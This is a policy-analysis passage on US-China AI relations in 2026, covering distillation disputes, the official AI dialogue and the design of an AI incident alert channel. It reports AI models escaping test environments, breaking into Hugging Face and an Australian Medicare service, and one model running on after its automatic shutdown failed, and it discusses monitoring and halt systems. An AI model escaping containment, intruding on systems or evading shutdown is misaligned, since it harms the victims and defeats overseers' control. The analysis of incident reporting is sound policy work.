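In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual training examples to improve an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers described a more systematic method in April 2025. They had OpenAI models write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the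 delivery company Meituan described a way to teach a small model to organise a team of AI agents by copying GPT-4o's plans.

Distillation transfers only selected skills from the teacher model, and the student model still needs advanced chips for its own training. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' next breakthrough.

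These papers show that Chinese researchers have trained models on the output of American models, since the researchers report doing so themselves. They are weaker evidence for the American accusation of aggressive, industrial-scale copying, because ten thousand examples is the scale of a modest research project.

### Why copying is hard to prove from outside

An American laboratory can see the questions its customers send, but not what they do with the answers. A developer copying a model may send hundreds of thousands of varied questions, but so may a company testing a customer-service chatbot. The developer can also spread its requests over many accounts, or buy access through an intermediary in another country, so that no single customer looks unusual.

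Examining a finished student model rarely shows whether it was trained on the teacher model's answers. It may write like the teacher or even identify itself by the teacher's name, but a model trained on ordinary web pages can pick up such habits by accident, because the internet is now full of text written by chatbots. Translating or rewriting the teacher's answers before training would also weaken the resemblance.

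The clearest proof would be the accused company's training records, which it has no reason to hand over. The accusing laboratory's logs can provide good circumstantial evidence. If hundreds of accounts share payment details and their questions methodically cover one skill, an innocent explanation is unlikely. But publishing those logs would show other copiers what to avoid, so outsiders usually have to take the accuser's word for part of the case. Here the accusers are American companies that compete with Chinese ones, and a US government that wants to keep the American companies ahead.

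### From Moonshot to the advisory on six companies

In July, three months after the White House's general accusation of theft, the United States accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. That month, US Commerce Department officials also raised distillation with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu. They warned that some of the copying could amount to intellectual property theft, according to three people who spoke to Reuters.

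The Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique in AI development. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft but made no concrete commitments. This account of their reply comes from an American official, and neither government responded to Reuters' questions about it.

China's defence is partly right. Distillation is common around the world and is not itself illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using their models' output to build competing models, so a developer that does this may be breaking a contract. It is less clear whether the developer is also stealing. The distinction matters because governments usually leave broken contracts to the companies concerned. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but does not tell companies to copy American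 models.

On 8 September three US security agencies issued an advisory that named six Chinese companies. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, The Next Web reported. Naming the companies made it easier for American firms to refuse them as customers and for Congress to demand penalties.

#### How much did it narrow the gap?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

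Neither side offered a measurement of how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress. The American view fits the fact that Chinese models have stayed some months behind, as one would expect if they were trained on the outputs of American models after release. It fits less well with the fact that a developer using distillation still needs skilled engineers and a strong model of its own to train. Distillation probably explains part of the Chinese progress, but the claim that it is the main cause remains unproven. A good test would be whether the gap widens once American laboratories get better at blocking copiers.

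The dispute is mainly commercial, but it also concerns security. A copied model may gain a dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software, without the original's tendency to refuse to help criminals. American laboratories could reduce that danger by limiting who can use their most capable models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so that fewer developers can query those models to copy them.

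The official talks continued despite the accusations. The officials in Chengdu discussed distillation in person in the same month as the accusation against Moonshot, and the AI dialogue opened later in September, after the advisory. Beijing may have decided not to risk the trade truce over a complaint about contracts.

### Chinese models in American companies

American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026) reported in July, in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open-weight models. The two practices are not equivalent, because Chinese companies publish these models for others to download and adapt, whereas American laboratories forbid rivals to train on their models' answers.

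On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They found that companies large and small were adopting them because the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples.

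The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want to build up American open models, which amounts to admitting that many companies have no American alternative they like as much.

The federal government has ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek. The order does not cover private companies, so it does not affect most American use of Chinese models.

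The risk depends on how a company uses the model. A Chinese developer receives whatever the company's staff type into its online service. If the company downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, the data can stay there, but the model could still have hidden faults that testers might miss, such as a tendency to write insecure code in certain situations. A ban on Chinese online services would address the data leak, but addressing the faults would require careful testing of downloaded models.

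Reliable tests for such faults would also help Chinese companies, which want to show foreign customers that their models are safe. This is one of the few public disputes in which both governments could gain from the testing work Bessent has proposed. The dispute concerns security and commerce, and is not known to have ended any official talks. The House chairs do not negotiate for the administration, so Beijing could treat their report as domestic politics.

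### Dalian, Geneva, Shanghai and Wuzhen

Four conferences between June and November gave the two countries further chances to compete for other governments' support. Americans and Chinese both spoke at the first, the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian, without any recorded walkout.

In July the United Nations opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The General Assembly had created the dialogue and a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The forum suited Beijing better than Washington because the Trump administration was hostile to UN governance of AI.

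China hosted the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, also in July. Brookings judged in a briefing guide for a separate AI forum on 23 July that the summer's summits showed a widening divide between the two countries. In November, China held its annual World Internet Conference in the eastern town of Wuzhen and received Trump in Shenzhen.

This rivalry is mostly about influence and markets. A country that adopts Chinese models and rules is more likely to buy Chinese equipment, and the White House hopes to sell its allies complete American packages for the same reason. Safety is a regular subject at such conferences, but governments can attend without revealing test results or reporting accidents. Brookings described the divide in July, but the official AI dialogue still opened two months later.

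### The companies that declined to meet

In July a bipartisan group from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, the first such visit in seven years. The members met Chinese officials, diplomats, think tank experts and business representatives to discuss AI, biotechnology and economic security. But they could not get many of the meetings they wanted, including with some of China's leading technology companies. The vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, described this as "itself a data point".

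Analysts quoted in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) thought Beijing was becoming more selective about whom it talked to on AI. The companies also had their own reasons to stay away. The commission reports every year on China's military, economic and technological development, and Congress can use its findings to justify new restrictions. The visit also coincided with Washington's accusations against Moonshot. A sensible company lawyer might have advised against the meeting without any instruction from the government.

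Chinese officials received the delegation, so a general boycott is unlikely. The refusals did not cancel any official talks, because the commission does not negotiate for the United States. They concerned commerce and military advantage more than safety, but they may make safety harder to discuss. Most of the engineers who know how Chinese models behave work for these companies, and American officials now have fewer chances to hear from them directly.

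## The official AI dialogue, June to December 2026

After the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent expected the AI talks to begin within four to eight weeks, in June or July. They began on 20 September. Neither government explained the delay, but in July they had still not settled the agenda or most of the participants.

Officials kept in touch over the summer, mostly about trade. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng spoke by video in July, and the vice premier raised concerns about recent American trade curbs, according to a headline in Global Times. That month, American commerce officials complained to Chinese regulators in Chengdu about distillation.

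In July 2026, AI models belonging to OpenAI escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open AI models and tools. Chinese delegates at Geneva in 2024 had reportedly dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, but the accident gave both governments a real case to discuss. By September, officials from both countries were citing it in public, though they drew different lessons from it.

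### The meeting in New York

The first AI dialogue took place at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. The bank lent the rooms because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of midtown, and it took no part in the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent led the American side with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. He Lifeng brought Li Chenggang, a senior trade negotiator.

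None of the four is an AI specialist. Lower-ranking teams continued the meetings on Monday and may have included engineers or model testers, but published reports don't name their members. In May, the former State Department official Melanie Hart had suggested judging China's seriousness by whether it sent technical experts, which nobody outside the talks can yet determine for either country.

Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of any AI incident serious enough to count as a national security event. He presented this as a means of communication rather than a treaty, and told reporters that moving "from opaque to more transparency" was very important for the two leading AI powers.

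Bessent told CNBC that he also wanted to discuss protocols that would give the two governments a shared understanding of the main dangers. He named runaway AI agents and non-state actors, including those operating in cyberspace, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's management rather than on a group of agents, and said that laboratories could slow their research whenever they liked. He therefore wanted China to give warnings about accidents, but would let American companies decide how to prevent them.

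The Americans had planned a somewhat wider agenda. Nikkei reported beforehand that they would raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and would ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The results announced later that week included no exchange between laboratories. That request may have been the hardest for either government to fulfill, because the laboratories are commercial rivals and American officials had just accused several Chinese ones of copying.

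China published much less about the meeting. Its official summary, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the trade discussions at some length and then notes in one sentence that the teams also discussed AI. It does not mention the American proposal. Li told reporters that the talks had been "not bad".

Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline. Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the idea, but it confirmed both the dialogue and the hotline within a week. In May, Bessent had also disclosed the planned dialogue several days before the Chinese foreign ministry did. This record makes his claim about military AI in November a little more believable, although Beijing confirmed the earlier agreements within days and has not confirmed that one.

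#### Keeping chips out

Greer said the AI talks excluded export controls on AI chips and on the machines that make them. Stanciuc notes that Beijing had wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than anything else. The Americans had also refused to negotiate over them in Geneva. The Chinese spent much of that meeting protesting, but are not known to have done so in New York.

China may have accepted the exclusion because it was now itself limiting imports of the H200, so easier access was worth less to it than in 2024. The setting probably helped too, because He Lifeng could complain about export restrictions in the trade talks, as he had in July, rather than in the AI session. In Geneva in 2024, Chinese diplomats had no other meeting that day in which to raise the subject.

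### Xi's state visit

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and held talks with Trump at the White House on the 24th. According to the Chinese summary in Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said the two countries should each use their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. He proposed continuing the dialogue on risks and benefits, jointly preventing malicious use and keeping the technology under human control.

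According to the same summary, Trump said that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. Press reports from Washington gave a different impression. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) noted that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears of AI as a threat to humanity. These accounts are compatible, since Trump could favour talks and still oppose restrictions. But the Chinese summary left out his reluctance, which made the two leaders appear closer than they were.

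#### Two announcements

The governments announced three results on AI: a continuing dialogue, another exchange in November and a channel for AI incidents. The White House published first, late on Friday night, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the first Chinese report, a short bulletin, about six hours later, on Saturday afternoon in Beijing. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gave a full Chinese list that evening.

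Both wordings appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and they differ in only a few places.

| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| First published, Washington time | 25 September, 11:29 pm | 26 September, about 5:24 am |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
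| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | Yes | Not mentioned |

In May, the White House published its results without mentioning AI, and China announced the dialogue separately. In September, the two governments' sentences matched so closely that officials must have negotiated them, as they had the sentence on nuclear weapons in Lima. Only the White House announced that the two sides had agreed on the name.

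The difference between "by" and "in" November mattered little in practice, because Bessent had already told CNBC that senior officials would meet on AI in Shenzhen in about two months. Neither text names the officials who would lead the next exchange or mentions model testing, laboratories or any limit on what a company may build.

AI is seventh of the eight results on China's list, after cooperation against drug trafficking and before the arrival of two giant pandas at the Atlanta zoo. A separate item covers the trade results, which include a new Board of Trade, tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and an extension of the arrangements the two trade teams made in Kuala Lumpur. The White House also announced that China would buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, which is not on the Chinese list.

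After the eight results, the Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It does not link this memorandum to the AI channel. The published texts leave open whether an accident with a military AI system would fall under the memorandum, the AI channel, or both.

### How Xie and Bessent described the dialogue

Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, told Newsweek the following week that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue and that the November round would help them "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (*China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI*, 2026). He saw the agreement as proof that AI could become a new area of cooperation, and called for "guardrails and brakes" instead of an arms race.

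The "brakes" Xie mentioned would go further than anything the governments had agreed, and further than Trump wanted. Xie did not say who would apply them or to which systems. He seemed more interested in American restrictions, warning Washington not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and calling technological decoupling a "real recipe for risk".

Xie also used the Hugging Face attack to argue for open-weight models. Hugging Face had used a Chinese open-weight model to stop the intrusion, and Xie said the model "came to the rescue". He concluded that openness does not create insecurity. The incident supports a narrower claim, that a freely available model can help the victim of an attack. Attackers can download the same model, so the incident does not settle the argument that Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio had in Paris. Bessent had blamed the incident on an American company's management, while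 Xie used it to promote the way Chinese companies release models.

Both men spoke on 10 November at a New York dinner for the sixtieth anniversary of the National Committee on US–China Relations. Xie spoke about the relationship as a whole. He called 2026 a milestone year because the presidents had visited each other's countries within six months, and he quoted a saying that the future is bright but the road is winding, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). He wanted more cooperation in trade, technology and culture.

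Bessent said that the United States had set up the AI dialogue "at President Trump's direction", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. It was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two governments to exchange best practices on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment "firmly in command". They were also setting up the direct channel for serious incidents.

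He acknowledged that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) quotes the remark and notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. His speech was a better guide than Xie's interview to what the Americans would accept, because it contained nothing like a proposal for a slowdown.

The United States expects an exchange on testing, but China had not publicly agreed to one when Bessent spoke. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary did not list testing or human authority over decisions as subjects for the talks. Beijing may well agree to an exchange, since Chinese scholars had said that they would welcome one on testing methods.

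### Was there a November round?

There is no known report that the promised November round took place.

The Americans expected to hold the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders met on 18 and 19 November. Bessent said in his speech that the presidents' meeting there would advance the dialogue. But EconoTimes reported that the two governments had not announced a separate date for an AI session by 17 November.

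Beijing's silence before the summit does not mean much. On 16 November the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it was in contact with Washington about a possible meeting of the presidents, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). It gave no date or place, although Bessent had announced the meeting on 10 November and the presidents met on 19 November.

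Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged in Shenzhen, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). On the same day, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump opposed global rules but did not reject the dialogue with China.

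*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the Chinese-language summary of the presidents' meeting, does not mention any past or future round of AI talks. It says that the presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", the phrase both now use for the relationship. Xi also said that communication between the two countries' teams needed to keep up with what the presidents had agreed. He was speaking about relations in general, but the remark would also apply to an AI dialogue that had met only once.

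In the summary, Beijing also dealt with the dispute over names by using the Chinese for "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's call for more cooperation on farm goods, energy and AI, and the ordinary Chinese term for AI when reporting Xi's words. The White House said Xi had agreed in September to adopt Trump's term, but the summary does not show him using it in November.

He Lifeng sat in on the presidents' meeting, and Bessent had travelled to China for it, so the two leaders of the dialogue had a chance to talk. According to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), Bessent told CNBC on his return that the understanding on military AI was among the trip's main achievements. If they also held a formal AI round, it is odd that neither government announced it, since the Chinese summary had mentioned AI within a day of the New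 York talks.

Five days after the summit, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin that the two countries had set the next dialogue for November (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). This is weak evidence that the round had not yet happened, because Abiri was summarising the September agreement, not reporting on events in Shenzhen.

Officials most likely discussed AI around the presidents' meeting and did not hold a formal session. The evidence would also fit a postponement or a session that both governments kept quiet. The public has seen no result from the dialogue since September beyond Bessent's account of the military understanding.

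The presidents are next expected to meet in December at the G20 summit, which the United States is hosting. Both said in September that they intended to go, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year and would give Bessent and He another chance to hold the missing round or explain what happened to it.

### AI talks at a trade table

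China's commerce ministry said the September dialogue took place "under" the trade consultation mechanism, but China's list of results from the state visit gives AI its own item, apart from trade. The dialogue may eventually become a separate process. For now, Bessent and He lead both the dialogue and the trade talks, and the dialogue's future depends heavily on how the trade talks go.

The arrangement's greatest advantage has been speed. Bessent proposed the incident alerts on 20 September, and both governments had announced a channel by the 26th. The Geneva meeting took six months to arrange, and the sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. Bessent and He also have regular reasons to see each other. In 2026 they met in Davos in January, in South Korea in May and in New York in September.

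The governments moved that quickly partly because they postponed the difficult questions. They agreed that a channel should exist without saying publicly what would count as an incident, and defining one will take much longer than six days. Still, the announced agreement to build a channel gives officials something to work on, which the Geneva talks never did.

#### The risk from tariff deadlines

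When the New York talks took place, the tariff truce was due to expire on 10 November. So was China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Asked whether the governments would extend the truce, Bessent said only that they had discussed it.

They agreed to an extension that week. Without it, Bessent and He could have spent November, the month they had promised to discuss AI, fighting over tariffs and metals. Either might then have cancelled the AI round to put pressure on the other, or had no time for it. The same risk will return when the extension runs out.

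In Shenzhen, Xi said that the two countries should lengthen their list of areas for cooperation and shorten their list of problems. AI safety is on the first list and American chip controls are on the second, so a Chinese negotiator could offer progress on one in return for progress on the other without formally linking them. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published on 12 November, came close to linking the two. It supported dialogue on AI but accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation while restricting exports of advanced technology.

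Neither government is known to have exchanged an AI promise for a tariff cut or a chip licence. The AI dialogue has continued despite several new American restrictions. Washington tightened its rules on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. By 24 November it had put Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, on an export blacklist with other Southeast Asian firms, according to a Caixin headline. But the dialogue has so far required little of either side. China will have more to bargain with once the Americans want something specific, such as a duty to report accidents at Chinese laboratories.

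#### The shortage of technical staff

Trade officials can agree that governments should compare their tests of AI models, but the comparison requires specialists from bodies such as CAISI and CnAISDA. If an American team found that a model could break into a bank's network and a Chinese team found that it could not, the specialists would have to work out whether both teams had given the model the same tools, number of attempts and amount of computing power. Neither government has announced that any such specialists will attend.

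They would also need technical advice on what to keep secret. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, and warned that distrust could get in the way. His suggestion is sensible, but a trade negotiator would struggle to judge which information is sensitive. For example, a harmless-looking list of test questions may show a rival which dangerous skills a laboratory has found in its own models.

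Even a good exchange of methods would not require any company to run the tests. Abiri argues that governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because an alert helps only after something has gone wrong. He adds that an idea that has become American policy is an obstacle to this. The US government's own reviews remain voluntary.

The two governments could keep the advantages of the trade channel and fill the gap by creating a permanent group of testers and engineers who report to Bessent and He. The ministers would supply the authority, and the specialists could keep working during a tariff dispute. The September texts do not provide for such a group. Until one exists, the dialogue depends on Bessent and He finding time for it alongside trade negotiations.

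## How an emergency channel for AI incidents would work

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, and neither has published a fuller text. Treasury Secretary Bessent has since said it would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). EconoTimes reported that by 17 November neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. Outside researchers have proposed answers to most of these questions.

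### From the laboratory to the other capital

#### Detection

An AI company will usually be the first to know about an incident. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI introduced monitoring tools meant to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Even if this process works as intended, an hour could pass before the company treats an incident as real.

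Victims of an AI incident may not notice it. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had escaped a test environment. Two affected companies learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them, according to the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026). The developer of an open-weight model may be unable to warn victims, because if someone downloads a Chinese model and runs it on rented computers, the company that made it has no logs to check.

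#### Telling the government

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the US government has not released the details of its voluntary review of new models. California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state rather than the federal government. Leading American developers have agreed to tell each other about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to their models and dangerous new abilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025). None of these arrangements would necessarily alert Washington to an accident within hours.

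Reports of AI incidents can arrive months late. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were closed to the public. The Australian authorities didn't hear about it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A three-month delay in alerting Beijing to an intrusion would look like a cover-up, particularly if Chinese investigators had already found the intruder.

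China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the think tank IAPS judge that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries. They would start building the channel anyway, because the risks are growing faster than the reporting systems.

#### The decision to notify

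Bessent proposed a threshold of an incident serious enough to count as a national security event, which leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever is on duty. Elmgren and Koh suggest defining an incident more fully, as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and so endangers life or property in a way that needs an urgent, large-scale response. Slow problems, such as a model's gradual decline in performance, would not count.

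*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a series of checks. Officials would first ask whether AI helped to cause the event and whether it falls outside the scheme, as military uses would. They would then look for a few triggers that call for an immediate alert, before anyone has confirmed any harm:

- an AI system has helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
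- someone has taken a model's weights, or trained parameters
- the developer has lost control of the system

Officials would rate other incidents on a five-level scale of harm, and consider whether stopping the spread required help from abroad.

The list of triggers would work better for stolen models. A thief who copies a frontier model has not yet endangered anyone, so the theft might not meet Elmgren and Koh's definition, although they list the uncontrolled spread of stolen weights as a case in which officials would need to talk. A short list is also easier to translate and leaves less to argue about during an emergency.

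Somebody must have the authority to send the alert. Elmgren and Koh suggest giving it to the State Department, with technical help from CAISI, the American testing centre. The Chinese counterparts would be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. This plan predates the September talks, which the US Treasury led under Bessent, and neither government has named an agency to host the channel.

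#### The message and the proof of who sent it

Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to technical facts and leave out accusations and intelligence. They recommend a standard form, which the two governments could base on existing ones such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. If officials agreed on the form in both languages beforehand, nobody would have to translate *anquan* during an emergency.

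The recipient also needs to know that the alert is genuine, because an AI model can write a convincing official message or imitate an official's voice. Neither government has said how it would check, but one ordinary method is a digital signature. The sender's computer combines the message with a secret key to produce a code, and the recipient checks the code with a matching public key that officials exchanged earlier, preferably in person. If anyone alters a word of the message, the check fails. A valid signature would show that the alert came from the American government, but Beijing would still have to decide whether its contents were true.

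#### The reply and any joint action

The officials who receive an alert would need to acknowledge it, ask questions and pass it quickly to engineers who understand it. Both capitals would probably need staff on duty day and night. Elmgren and Koh favour the Cyberspace Administration partly because it could send a warning to technical experts without first taking it up the political hierarchy.

Under their plan, neither government would have to do anything after an alert. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would add a joint review after each incident, as part of a standing dialogue modelled on the two countries' regular military talks about safety at sea. Joint action during an incident could be fairly simple. Each government could ask cloud companies on its own territory to shut down the accounts an escaped agent was using, without letting foreign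 inspectors in.

### Lessons from earlier hotlines

The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* compares the planned channel to a nuclear hotline. Washington and Moscow set up the original hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slow ordinary diplomacy was. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) recounts that during the crisis the Soviet ambassador depended on a telegraph messenger and could only pray that he would not "stop to chat on the way with some girl". *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) traces the hotline agreement to an American working paper of December 1962 on the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failed communication.

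The 1963 link carried written text, so messages could not be misheard as they might be in a telephone call. Leaders used it to try to calm crises, including the Six-Day War of 1967. The 1963 agreement did not say which events required a message, but a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents required the Soviet Union and the United States to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Because the duty included unexplained incidents, a government could not wait until it had found the cause before notifying the other.

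The 1971 agreement also covered warnings of planned missile launches. Ruhl would like a similar agreement on AI, with advance notice of major training runs and new military systems. The 1971 agreement is a good model for accidents, but notice of training runs would be much harder to obtain, because a competitor would learn when to expect the next model. Ruhl pointed out that American companies already had to notify their own government of training runs under a Biden order, which Trump has since revoked.

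In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchanged routine notices under arms control treaties. A State Department official runs the American centre, with a senior military officer as deputy. Elmgren and Koh suggest an AI version with a deputy from CAISI. Exchanging routine notices may be the centres' most useful function, because staff who do it every week will know how to send an urgent message.

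The United States and China have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and a separate military telephone line since 2008. According to Elmgren and Koh, China did not answer American calls on the hotline after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The military line went unused during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. Even when both sides are willing, a call on the military line takes 48 hours' notice to arrange.

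The Belgrade case is the most worrying precedent for an AI channel. The United States said the bombing was a mistake, as a government might if its AI system attacked a foreign network by accident, but Beijing would not take the call. A written alert would at least reach Chinese officials who refused to talk, and they could act on it without replying.

One reported success came in 2020, when American officials learned that Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack and General Mark Milley allegedly promised his counterpart that he would call before any attack. Ruhl cautions that hotlines are hard to assess because most of the messages are classified.

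### The OpenAI pause as a test case

On 20 September 2026, the day Bessent proposed incident alerts to the Chinese in New York, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. It contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, TechSpot reported.

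According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the resulting pause in training and evaluating its most capable models lasted from 20 September to 1 October. The company disclosed the escape publicly on 25 September and rated it less severe than earlier incidents.

The escape would not meet Elmgren and Koh's definition, because it endangered no life or property and needed no large-scale response. It probably wasn't a national security event either. Whether it would qualify under the list of triggers depends on what "loss of control" means. OpenAI could stop the model and eventually did, but its automatic controls had failed and the model was acting outside its limits. A cautious official could have justified an alert during those two and a half hours.

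The July attack on Hugging Face was a better candidate for an alert, because the models broke into another organisation's systems. If the victim had been a Chinese company, an alert would clearly have been appropriate.

An alert about the September escape could have contained the following details.

| Detail | How it would help Beijing | What it would give away |
|---|---|---|
| When the model got out and whether it was still running | Officials would know whether to search for an intruder | How quickly OpenAI detects and stops an escape |
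| Which outside systems it contacted | Chinese network operators could check their records | Some of the model's activity during research |
| Whether anyone had told it to leave | It would help distinguish an accident from an attack | Little, though Beijing could not check the answer |
| What the model was able to do | Officials could judge the danger | The abilities of an unreleased American model |
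| How it got out | Chinese laboratories could look for the same fault | A weakness that other American laboratories might share |

A sensible alert would include the times, the systems contacted and a statement that nobody had ordered the escape. It could describe the model's abilities in general terms and leave out the method until American laboratories had fixed the fault. China would then have enough information to protect its networks but would learn less about how to attack OpenAI's.

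OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If the system fails, OpenAI's most capable models also stop producing output, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). If the system works, similar escapes should end before anyone could draft an alert, and the channel could handle them as routine reports.

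### An attack of unknown origin

Suppose an AI agent starts shutting down computers at a Chinese port. It runs on rented servers in a third country, and nobody knows who launched it. An American laboratory finds signs in its logs that the agent may be using one of its models. The laboratory tells the US government, which has to decide whether to warn the Chinese government.

Chinese officials could read a warning as an admission that an American weapon had escaped, or suspect that Washington had invented an accident to hide a deliberate attack. But if Washington kept quiet and Beijing later found the American model, the silence would look like guilt. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that such misreadings are more likely because the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

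A simple denial would not help much. In an invented example, Beijing initially considers an accident and an attack equally likely. An innocent American government would send a denial 90% of the time, and a guilty one would send it 80% of the time, because lying is easy. A denial would then raise Beijing's estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to only 53% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)).

Now suppose the message lists the agent's servers and accounts, so that Chinese engineers can stop the agent. A government that wanted the attack to succeed would send this information perhaps one time in ten. The probability that the attack was an accident then rises to 90%. An alert would therefore be most convincing if it helped the victim end the attack. A very determined attacker might still sacrifice a small operation to protect a larger one, and Chinese engineers would be right to test the information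 before acting on it.

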